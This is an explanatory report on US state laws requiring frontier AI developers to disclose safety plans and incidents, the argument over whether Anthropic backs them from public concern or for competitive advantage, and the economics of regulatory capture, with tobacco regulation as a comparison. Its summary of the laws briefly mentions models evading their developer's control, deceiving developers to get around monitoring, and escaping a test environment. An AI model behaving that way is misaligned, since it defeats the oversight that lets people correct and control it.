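# Why AI developers back or oppose frontier AI disclosure laws: public interest, raising rivals' costs and regulatory capture

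## What frontier AI disclosure laws require, and the dispute over company support

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the government. The laws do not set a level of safety, and no official has to approve the plan or the model before release. By December 2026, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted such laws.

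Some of the companies subject to these laws endorsed them, beginning with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its critics think it wants rules that will hold back its competitors, while Anthropic argues that the public needs to know what AI companies are building. Judging between these accounts takes some knowledge of what the laws require and which companies they cover.

### One template in three states

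California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text copies most of California's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. That law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its heaviest duties don't apply until 2028.

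Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Because developers generally release the same model everywhere, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the shared template as a de facto national standard.

The laws concern only what they define as catastrophic risk. The definition is nearly identical in the enacted California text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also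 have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Biased hiring software and bad medical advice fall outside all this.

Legislators required disclosure rather than setting standards partly because they did not think they knew enough to set them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)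 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast. California may go beyond disclosure. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification.

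### Two thresholds, and the duties attached to each

A developer's obligations depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about four months to reach that total. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is also a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a very large corporation counts as large whatever its own sales.

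A startup that trains only below 10^26 operations therefore has no duties under these laws, however rich it is. The rest divide as follows.

| Duty | Who bears it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
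| Same, with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers on safety staff | Every frontier developer | Yes | No provision | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
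| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large only | Yes | No provision | Yes |
| Ownership statement and a share of the state's costs | Large only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside compliance audit | Large only | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

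The duties on smaller frontier developers are very light. Their transparency report needs the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Much of that would appear in an ordinary product announcement. The civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing one of those fines. (In California an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue it.)

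It is unclear whether a startup is covered if it does a little extra training on somebody else's very large model. The count of operations includes the original training run as well as fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which could be read as including such a startup. If so, the startup would have the light duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. California's Department of Technology must also recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the thresholds, and the legislature noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day need a separate law.

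A large developer's central duty is to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and the risks of using models inside the company before release. The developer decides what to write on each subject, but once it has published the framework, it commits a violation if it fails to follow it or makes a materially false statement about following it. It can change the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Because the developer chooses the commitments that are enforced, it can reduce its risk of a violation by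 promising less.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. It covers four things: access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the deception clause covers events that cause no harm, so if a model escaped from a test environment and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if that clause applied.

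Much of the information never reaches the public. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets anonymized yearly reports. The first are due in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The whistleblower rules are narrow as well. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility in California to this group. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who raised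 the concern, so Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison is mistaken in treating the Illinois channel as an advance on California.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a test based on computing power with a $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

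### The parties

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has made safety central to its public identity. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came to endorse the three-state template as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Google develops the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released the weights of many of its models for others to download and adapt. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok chatbot. Smaller developers include startups that train their own models and firms that adapt other people's.

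Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and has campaigned against state regulation of AI development. Trade associations lobby for technology companies as a group, though their members sometimes disagree. Safety groups are on the other side of the dispute. Three advocacy organizations, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025).

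### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

The dispute over Anthropic's motives became public two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes him describing himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. He also called on AI developers to be open about their work and to take the public's worries seriously, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

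David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered the next day on X. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He also replied on X that work with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*).

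The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and endorsed the California bill after the moratorium failed in Congress. Anthropic's actions are equally consistent with seeking an advantage and with thinking that some regulation was better than none.

"Principally responsible" looks too strong, since advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025. But Anthropic was also involved. While the main state bills were under discussion, it published a model transparency law for legislators that would apply only to the largest developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

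In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast he co-hosts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length on X. Kahn (2026) covered the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and give smaller competitors an edge. As evidence, he said the rules Anthropic had favored exempted less capable models and companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks answered that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", like the state offices that license drivers, and that models would wait in line for tests and approval while China raced ahead.

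None of the three state laws requires approval of a model, so Sacks's picture of a queue does not describe them. New York and Illinois come closest, since a large developer may not operate there without a current ownership statement on file and its fee paid, but that is registration, not approval. Amodei's answer is stronger because the thresholds do exempt nearly all startups, but it leaves out Anthropic's other competitors. The exemption does not help a rival that has just passed $500 million in revenue, and Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion, 130 times that threshold.

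### Three readings and two questions

Company support for these laws has three common explanations, whose economics the next section sets out:

- On the public-interest reading, a firm backs a rule because it expects the rule to reduce harm to others.
- On the "bootleggers and Baptists" reading, sincere advocates supply the moral case for a rule, and firms that stand to profit from it add their support.
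- On the regulatory capture reading, the industry shapes the rule to serve itself, either by adding requirements that keep others out or by weakening the ones that bind it.

Sacks had exclusionary capture in mind, but some of the local reporting on SB 53 points to capture that weakens the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. That wider pattern is compatible with this second kind of capture, but legislators who wanted a workable first step could have produced it without any capture.

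Sacks's post also combined two claims that need different evidence. "Strategy" is a claim about why Anthropic supports a law, which is best judged by its conduct, such as which amendments it sought and whether it kept supporting a bill that became more expensive for it. "Damaging the startup ecosystem" is a claim about the law's effect on competition, which depends on what compliance costs and who has to pay. Either claim can be true without the other. A company might back disclosure out of honest worry and still gain from it, because the same paperwork is a greater burden for a rival with $600 million in revenue than for a company with $65 billion. A company might also back a law in the hope of hurting startups and find that the thresholds exempt them all.

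## How a firm can gain from a rule it must obey

A rule that costs a firm money can still raise its profits if the rule costs competitors more or keeps new ones out. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out most of the ways this can happen. In some of their explanations, the firm's support for the rule does the public no harm, or even some good, but these can look very similar to explanations in which the firm gains at the public's expense.

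### Stigler, Yandle and two kinds of capture

The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that a powerful industry would prefer rules to cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which share it until little is left for each, while control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

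Stigler also expected small firms to do better in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. So a threshold that exempts startups doesn't by itself refute his theory.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat it as the source of the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that its most famous line claims too much.

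Bruce Yandle explained how a rule that enriches a few firms can pass a democratic legislature. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but he met industry representatives who did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He named his theory after two groups that can, without meeting, support the same laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they shut the legal competition for a day.

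The economist Thomas Lyon gives an example from the coal industry in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003). In the late 1970s, environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal together won a requirement that every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from its smoke, however little sulfur its coal contained. This weakened the main selling point of western producers, which was that their coal was low in sulfur. Requiring scrubbers even for low-sulfur coal makes more sense as a favor to the eastern producers than as protection for the public.

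Stigler and Yandle both had in mind rules that protect firms from competition. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a rule or its enforcement weakened. They suspect this is easier to organize than protection from competition, since weaker rules save every firm money, while a barrier to entry helps some firms at the expense of others.

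Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough, because almost any policy leaves somebody better off. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having.

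### When a higher cost means a higher profit

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways of attacking a competitor. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a rival loses money right away and may never earn it back. A firm that raises its rival's costs can profit at once, even if the rival stays in business, because the rival cuts its output and the price rises. The paper lists product standards and other government regulations as ways to raise a rival's costs, and notes that a mandatory standard may cost the firm that backs it almost nothing.

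A firm profits from a rule when the rule raises the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The firm then earns more even if it sells the same amount, and it can often earn still more by adjusting that amount.

In their model, one dominant firm faces many small rivals, and the price depends on what it costs those rivals to produce one more unit (their marginal cost). The strategy pays if

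rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in own average cost > 1 + D ÷ [(1 − s) × S]

where s is the dominant firm's market share, D measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and S measures how strongly the small rivals' output responds to price. If the dominant firm has half the market and D equals S, its rivals' costs must rise more than three times as much as its own. The more easily buyers can do without the product, the harder the condition is to meet.

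A market with two equal firms is easier to follow. Suppose the price equals 100 minus total output, and each firm spends 40 on every unit. Each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as given, an arrangement that economists call Cournot competition. If firm one sells one more unit, it receives the price p but lowers the price of everything else it sells by 1. It therefore expands until its output equals its margin, p minus its unit cost. Firm two does the same. Adding the two outputs together and setting the sum equal to 100 − p gives

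p = (100 + firm one's unit cost + firm two's unit cost) ÷ 3

When each firm's unit cost is 40, the price is 60, and each firm sells 20 units at a margin of 20, for a profit of 400. A rule that raises unit costs changes these figures as follows.

| Added to firm one's unit cost | Added to its rival's unit cost | Price | Firm one's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
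| 1 | 5 | 62 | 441 | 289 |
| 3 | 5 | 62.67 | 387 | 312 |
| 5 | 5 | 63.33 | 336 | 336 |

In the second row, the price rises by 2 and firm one's cost rises by 1, so firm one gains. In the third row, the rival's cost still rises more than firm one's, but the price rises by less than firm one's cost does, so firm one loses. In general, if the rule adds *a* to firm one's cost and *b* to its rival's, the price rises by (a + b)/3 and firm one's margin changes by (b − 2a)/3. Firm one gains only if its rival's cost rises more than twice as much as its own.

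The factor of two applies only to a market with two firms. With five identical firms, one gains if the other four each face a cost increase more than 1.25 times its own. If the law exempts two of those four, the factor rises to 2.5 because fewer burdened rivals push up the price. Exemptions therefore make it harder for a firm to gain from the rule, even when some large rivals remain covered.

A firm does not always have to be hurt less than its rivals to gain from a rule. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, showed that a rule can sometimes raise profits for competing firms on both sides of a market. This can happen when the rule raises the cost of the last units produced by more than it raises average cost, and buyers have few alternatives. The firms then cut output together, much as in a cartel.

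### Fixed costs and the firm that never enters

The costs considered so far grow with output, but most disclosure costs do not. Writing a safety framework or running a whistleblower channel costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. In the example, a fixed cost of 10 for each firm doesn't change what either gains by selling another unit, so the price stays at 60 and each earns 390.

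Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 400, and a rule costs firm one 10 and its rival 50. The rival's profit falls to 350, but firm one's also falls, to 390. A fixed cost helps firm one only if it leads the rival to leave the market, stay out of it or compete less hard, perhaps because the rival has less money to invest. Evidence that paperwork burdens a smaller company more is therefore not enough to show that a larger one gains.

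The simplest case is a rule that keeps a rival out of the market. Suppose firm one is alone in the market and a second firm is considering entering, at a one-time cost of 395. Without the rule, the second firm would earn 400 before that cost and make a profit of 5, so it enters, and firm one also earns 400. If the rule adds a fixed compliance cost of 10 for each firm, the second firm would lose 5 by entering, so it stays out. Firm one then charges the monopoly price of 70, sells 30 units and earns 900. After its own compliance cost it keeps 890, more than twice what it would have earned without the rule.

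The first firm gains only if entry would be barely profitable for the second firm without the rule. If entry cost 300, the second firm would enter anyway, and the first would be 10 poorer. The rule changes the second firm's decision only when entry costs between 390 and 400, a range as wide as the compliance cost.

Exempting entrants removes the gain. The second company enters as before, and firm one alone pays the cost of 10 and ends up with 390. This is the strongest theoretical support for Anthropic's defense that the thresholds protect startups. But an entrant that expects to outgrow its exemption will count the later cost when it decides whether to enter, so an exemption that ends at $500 million in revenue only postpones the burden.

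Other industries give reason to take fixed compliance costs seriously. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of US drug approval and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which may have made people safer while favoring large firms. But AI developers already face very large entry costs. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that training the most capable models was so expensive, and running them so cheap by comparison, that the market tended toward monopoly even without regulation. It treated strategic lobbying as a further possible barrier. When entry costs are that high, a modest reporting duty will rarely keep out a company that could otherwise enter.

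### Delay, exposure and open weights

A rule can also delay a rival. If a developer must finish its documentation before it can release a model, a company with a large compliance department may lose a day, while a smaller one loses several weeks. In a market where a model may lead for only a few months, that delay could cost the smaller company more than the staff time spent on compliance. The existing state laws don't make anyone wait for approval, so delay would matter much more under a law that required testing or a license.

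Disclosure may also embarrass competitors. Once every large developer has to publish its safety framework, customers and journalists can compare them, and a developer with thorough practices may win business from one whose framework is thin. This would raise the more thorough developer's profits without raising anyone's production costs. Such comparison is also one of the ways disclosure is supposed to protect the public, so a developer doesn't make a law worse by backing it in the expectation of comparing well.

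A duty to monitor use or to shut down a dangerous model would be easy to meet for a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, and perhaps impossible for one that releases the model's weights. A closed developer can watch how customers use its model, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do little about the copies, and users may remove the safeguards. The details of what a published framework must promise could create this gap between developers, though the duty to publish one doesn't. A company that sells access to closed models could gain from such a provision, but it could also believe that released weights are more dangerous.

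### When every developer wants the same mandate

Companies that support regulation often say they want a level playing field. They argue that each developer would be willing to disclose if the others did too, but would be at a disadvantage if it disclosed alone.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by holding back, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither held back. Suppose two developers each earn 6 when neither discloses. Disclosure costs a developer 4, in staff time and in ideas that its competitor can copy. When one discloses, it is also worth 3 to each of them, because outside scrutiny reduces the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry.

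| | Developer B discloses | Developer B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A discloses | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 5, B earns 9 |
| Developer A does not | A earns 9, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by not disclosing, and the same is true for B. So neither discloses, and both earn 6 when they could have earned 8. A law with an expected penalty above 1 for not disclosing would lead both to disclose. Both developers should support it out of self-interest, even though it costs each of them the same amount. In the Cournot example, by contrast, equal cost increases left both firms worse off.

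The argument assumes that disclosure helps prevent accidents, which benefits all developers. If it did not, the mandate would leave each developer with 2. The argument also assumes that competition is what keeps developers from disclosing. Vipra and Korinek give some support for this second assumption by warning that competitive pressure could lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

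A developer's motive for backing a mandate is hard to identify when it already discloses, whether from conviction or to impress customers. That developer earns 5 and its silent rival earns 9. A mandate would give each of them 8, so the discloser campaigns for the law and the rival fights it. An observer would see a company supporting a rule that adds nothing to its own costs but adds to its competitor's, as it would if it were trying to raise its rival's costs. The two explanations differ over whether the disclosure makes anyone safer, which an observer can't learn from the lobbying.

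### Signaling, heading off harsher rules, and reputation

A company may also go beyond the law to change it. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) considers a government that would like to require a cleaner technology but does not know how much it would cost. One firm can adopt the technology more cheaply than its rival. It would profit from a mandate whether the technology was cheap or fairly expensive, so the government has no reason to believe its claim that the cost is low. The firm therefore adopts the technology voluntarily and accepts lower profits for a while. If doing so is worthwhile only when the cost is low, the government can infer that compliance is cheap and imposes the rule on everyone.

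This works only if the firm gains from the rule even though its own costs rise. In Denicolò's two-firm case, that again means its rival's cost must rise more than twice as much as its own. The government must also be unwilling to regulate without the signal, and future profits must matter enough to make up for the profits lost early on. If future profits matter a great deal, even a firm with high costs may sometimes adopt the technology as a bluff, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, such a bluff is possible only when the period after regulation counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it.

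Denicolò gives two real examples, the oil company Arco and the chemical company DuPont. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s, asked California's regulators to base their standards on it, and supported strict rules that the industry's trade association opposed. A later study found that the industry became more concentrated. DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them. Two years later, governments agreed to a complete phase-out, and DuPont gained the most because it had a long lead in substitutes. Lyon concludes in *Regulation* that the environmental benefits probably outweighed the loss of competition.

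The Cournot example shows that a firm's gain and a public benefit can go together. When the rule added 1 to firm one's cost and 5 to its rival's, firm one gained 41, its rival lost 111, and buyers lost 78 through higher prices and lower sales. Together, they lost 148. If the rule prevented 200 worth of harm to other people, society would be 52 better off, but if it prevented only 100, society would be 48 worse off. Firm one gains 41 in both cases, so its gain is not evidence of whether the rule is good. Salop and colleagues make the related point that disproving the self-interested explanation for a rule would not prove the public-interest one.

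Firms can also accept mild restraints, hoping to avoid severe ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled consumers who must pay to organize a political campaign. If an industry improves its conduct enough, a campaign is no longer worth the expense. They found that US firms cut their toxic chemical releases when the threat of regulation increased, which they measured by growth in conservation group membership.

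Their paper is about voluntary restraint, but the reasoning extends to supporting a mild law. If a strict law would cost a developer 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, its expected cost is 30. If a mild law costs 10 and lowers the chance of the strict one to 5%, the expected total is 15, so the developer should support the mild law even if no rival pays more than it does. The public may lose a stronger law this way, but it may also gain, since a modest law that passes is better than an ambitious one that fails, and activists can still push for a stronger law later.

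Denicolò observes that firms behave differently depending on whether they are signaling or trying to head off harsher rules. A signaling firm wants its rivals to face tougher regulation and may lobby for it. A firm trying to head off regulation would prefer no new rule at all, and its competitors usually agree. Heading off harsher rules is therefore a good explanation when a company supports a modest disclosure law and then asks Congress to forbid anything stronger, but a poor one when the company goes on to push for a stricter law.

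Reputation is a simpler motive. A public endorsement might help a developer recruit researchers who worry about AI, or win customers who want a careful supplier. The developer also gives up little by endorsing a law that is going to pass anyway. Innes and Sam (2008) list related reasons why firms go beyond environmental law, including avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. Lyon thought the evidence for "green" marketing was modest and that influence over regulation mattered more. That may not hold for AI, where many customers are businesses and governments that could suffer directly from a supplier's mistakes.

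### The theory applied to AI

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument to AI. It calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and casts them as the Baptists, with the big developers as the bootleggers. It argues that the resulting law is still flawed, because compliance costs fall most heavily on small firms and newcomers. It traces the developers' motive to competition. Technical leadership has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure might well want the state's help. The institute adds that some firms may also help write the rules because they expect worse ones otherwise.

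This argument is right that advocates' good faith doesn't show who gains from a law. But it shows only that firms have a motive, and Carpenter and Moss would also ask for evidence that firms acted on it and that regulation shifted away from the public interest. The argument also depends on the costs falling on small firms, which is true of some proposed AI laws but mostly untrue of the three enacted disclosure laws. And the claim that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for the law leaves out any harm the law prevents, though the Baptists might be right about the danger.

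In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) is suspicious of new technology laws in general. He argues that large companies have more at stake in the details of such laws than the scattered public does, so they end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He would rely mainly on existing law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence. His argument applies equally to corrosive capture and to barriers against startups, but courts can compensate people only after a harm has happened, which would help little after a catastrophe.

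Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, looks at competition among governments as well as companies. When rules differ between jurisdictions, companies can choose the most convenient jurisdiction, but the market is also fragmented and more expensive to serve. A developer might therefore back a common standard to avoid following dozens of separate ones, even if the standard doesn't hurt its rivals.

### Five tests of a firm's support

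Courts are unlikely to settle what a developer intended, because US antitrust law generally protects attempts to persuade the government, even when a company's purpose is to damage its competitors. This rule is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In 1961, the Court protected a campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt trucking companies. In 1965, it protected lobbying by large coal companies and a miners' union for higher minimum wages that smaller mines would struggle to pay. The main exception is for a sham, such as a string of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival. A developer that openly supported a disclosure law to harm its competitors would therefore usually break no antitrust law.

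That leaves the developer's conduct as evidence. Five tests are useful here, and the explanations make different predictions about each.

| Test | Public interest | Bootleggers and Baptists | Capture that excludes rivals | Capture that weakens rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the added cost? | The supporter pays its share or more | Mostly rivals | Mostly rivals or entrants | Nobody pays much |
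| Does support survive when the rule exceeds the supporter's own practice? | Yes, if the rule still reduces harm | Only if rivals' costs rise by enough more | Only if rivals' costs rise by enough more | No |
| Does the firm seek a shield or ceiling in return? | No | It doesn't need one | It doesn't need one | Yes |
| What do its rivals do? | No clear prediction | Oppose the rule, while sincere advocates campaign for it | Oppose the rule | Join the effort |
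| Does the firm strengthen or weaken the text? | Strengthens it | Mostly leaves it to the advocates | Adds duties that rivals find hard to meet | Weakens it |

None of these signs is enough to establish a company's motive. A low cost to the supporter is suspicious, but a company that sincerely cares about safety will also face low costs, because it will already be doing much of what the law requires. Continued support for a rule that goes beyond the company's own practice is better evidence of sincerity, because the company will have to spend money to comply, though the rule may cost its rivals more than twice as much. A company may also drop its support because a bill has become badly designed.

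A developer's request for a liability shield, which would protect it from being sued for specified harms, is hard to explain as concern for the people who might be harmed. A request for a ceiling, such as a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, is more ambiguous, because the developer may want to avoid conflicting state requirements. A federal law that matched the strictest state's would simplify compliance without weakening protection, but one that replaced state laws with almost nothing would be much closer to corrosive capture.

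Rivals may oppose a disclosure law whether its supporter wants to raise their costs or already discloses and wants a level playing field. Amendments also need careful reading, because deleting a duty may remove a pointless burden, and adding one may hurt a competitor more than it protects anyone, as the scrubber requirement did in the coal industry.

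## Tobacco, toys and data privacy: regulation and large firms in other industries

No AI disclosure law has been in force for a full year, so it is too early to measure how these laws affect competition. Rules in other industries have longer records. Market leaders supported the US toy safety law of 2008 and the US tobacco law of 2009. Large technology companies tried to soften the European Union's data protection regulation, but some of them gained market share under it.

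### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

In February 2000, Philip Morris USA, the maker of Marlboro, decided to seek regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even though it and other tobacco companies were then arguing in the Supreme Court that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. They won the case in March. Barker (2009) argues in *Thank You for Regulating* that the company had come to want a regulator whose powers it could help design.

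Congress took nine more years to create one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), similar bills passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009. Philip Morris supported the act, calling it tough but fair. AOL News' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill* (2009) reported that the company's chief rivals opposed it, saying that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share.

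Some of the act's sincere supporters agreed with Philip Morris's rivals that it could strengthen the company. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, conceded this to Investor's Business Daily but still argued for FDA regulation. This is a clear case of bootleggers and Baptists, except that the two groups knew about each other and bargained over the text. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner put the tobacco industry's lobbying since 2003 at $155 million, including $83 million by Altria, Philip Morris USA's parent company, though those totals were not limited to this bill.

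The act could protect a market leader in two ways. It restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than famous ones do. The Washington Times (2009) listed a ban on tobacco-brand sponsorship of sports and entertainment events and limits on outdoor advertising near schools, along with a ban on flavored cigarettes. (The flavor ban exempted menthol. That favored Lorillard, an opponent of the act, whose main brand was the menthol cigarette Newport.)

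The act also made new products hard to introduce. According to Altria's *2025 Annual Report*, a cigarette that was on sale on February 15, 2007 can stay on the market without FDA review as long as its maker does not modify it. Newer products need the FDA's permission. Most applicants tried to show "substantial equivalence", meaning their product matched an older one or differed only in ways that raised no new questions of public health. Those who applied by March 22, 2011 could sell the product while they waited for a decision, but later applicants had to get permission before selling it.

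GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, counted 3,788 such applications by January 2013. Of these, 3,165 had met the deadline. The other 623 were for products that companies could not sell without a decision. By late June 2013, the FDA had made final decisions on only six of the 3,788 and had approved two. GAO attributed the delay to incomplete applications and the need to hire and train new staff, among other causes. The FDA was not short of money, since it had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected from the industry. The FDA later said that it had resolved 93% of more than 2,500 applications for products not yet on sale, and had approved 601.

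These delays applied to Philip Morris too. But a company with half the market needs a new brand less than its competitors do, so an equal delay can still favor it.

### Did the tobacco act lock in market shares?

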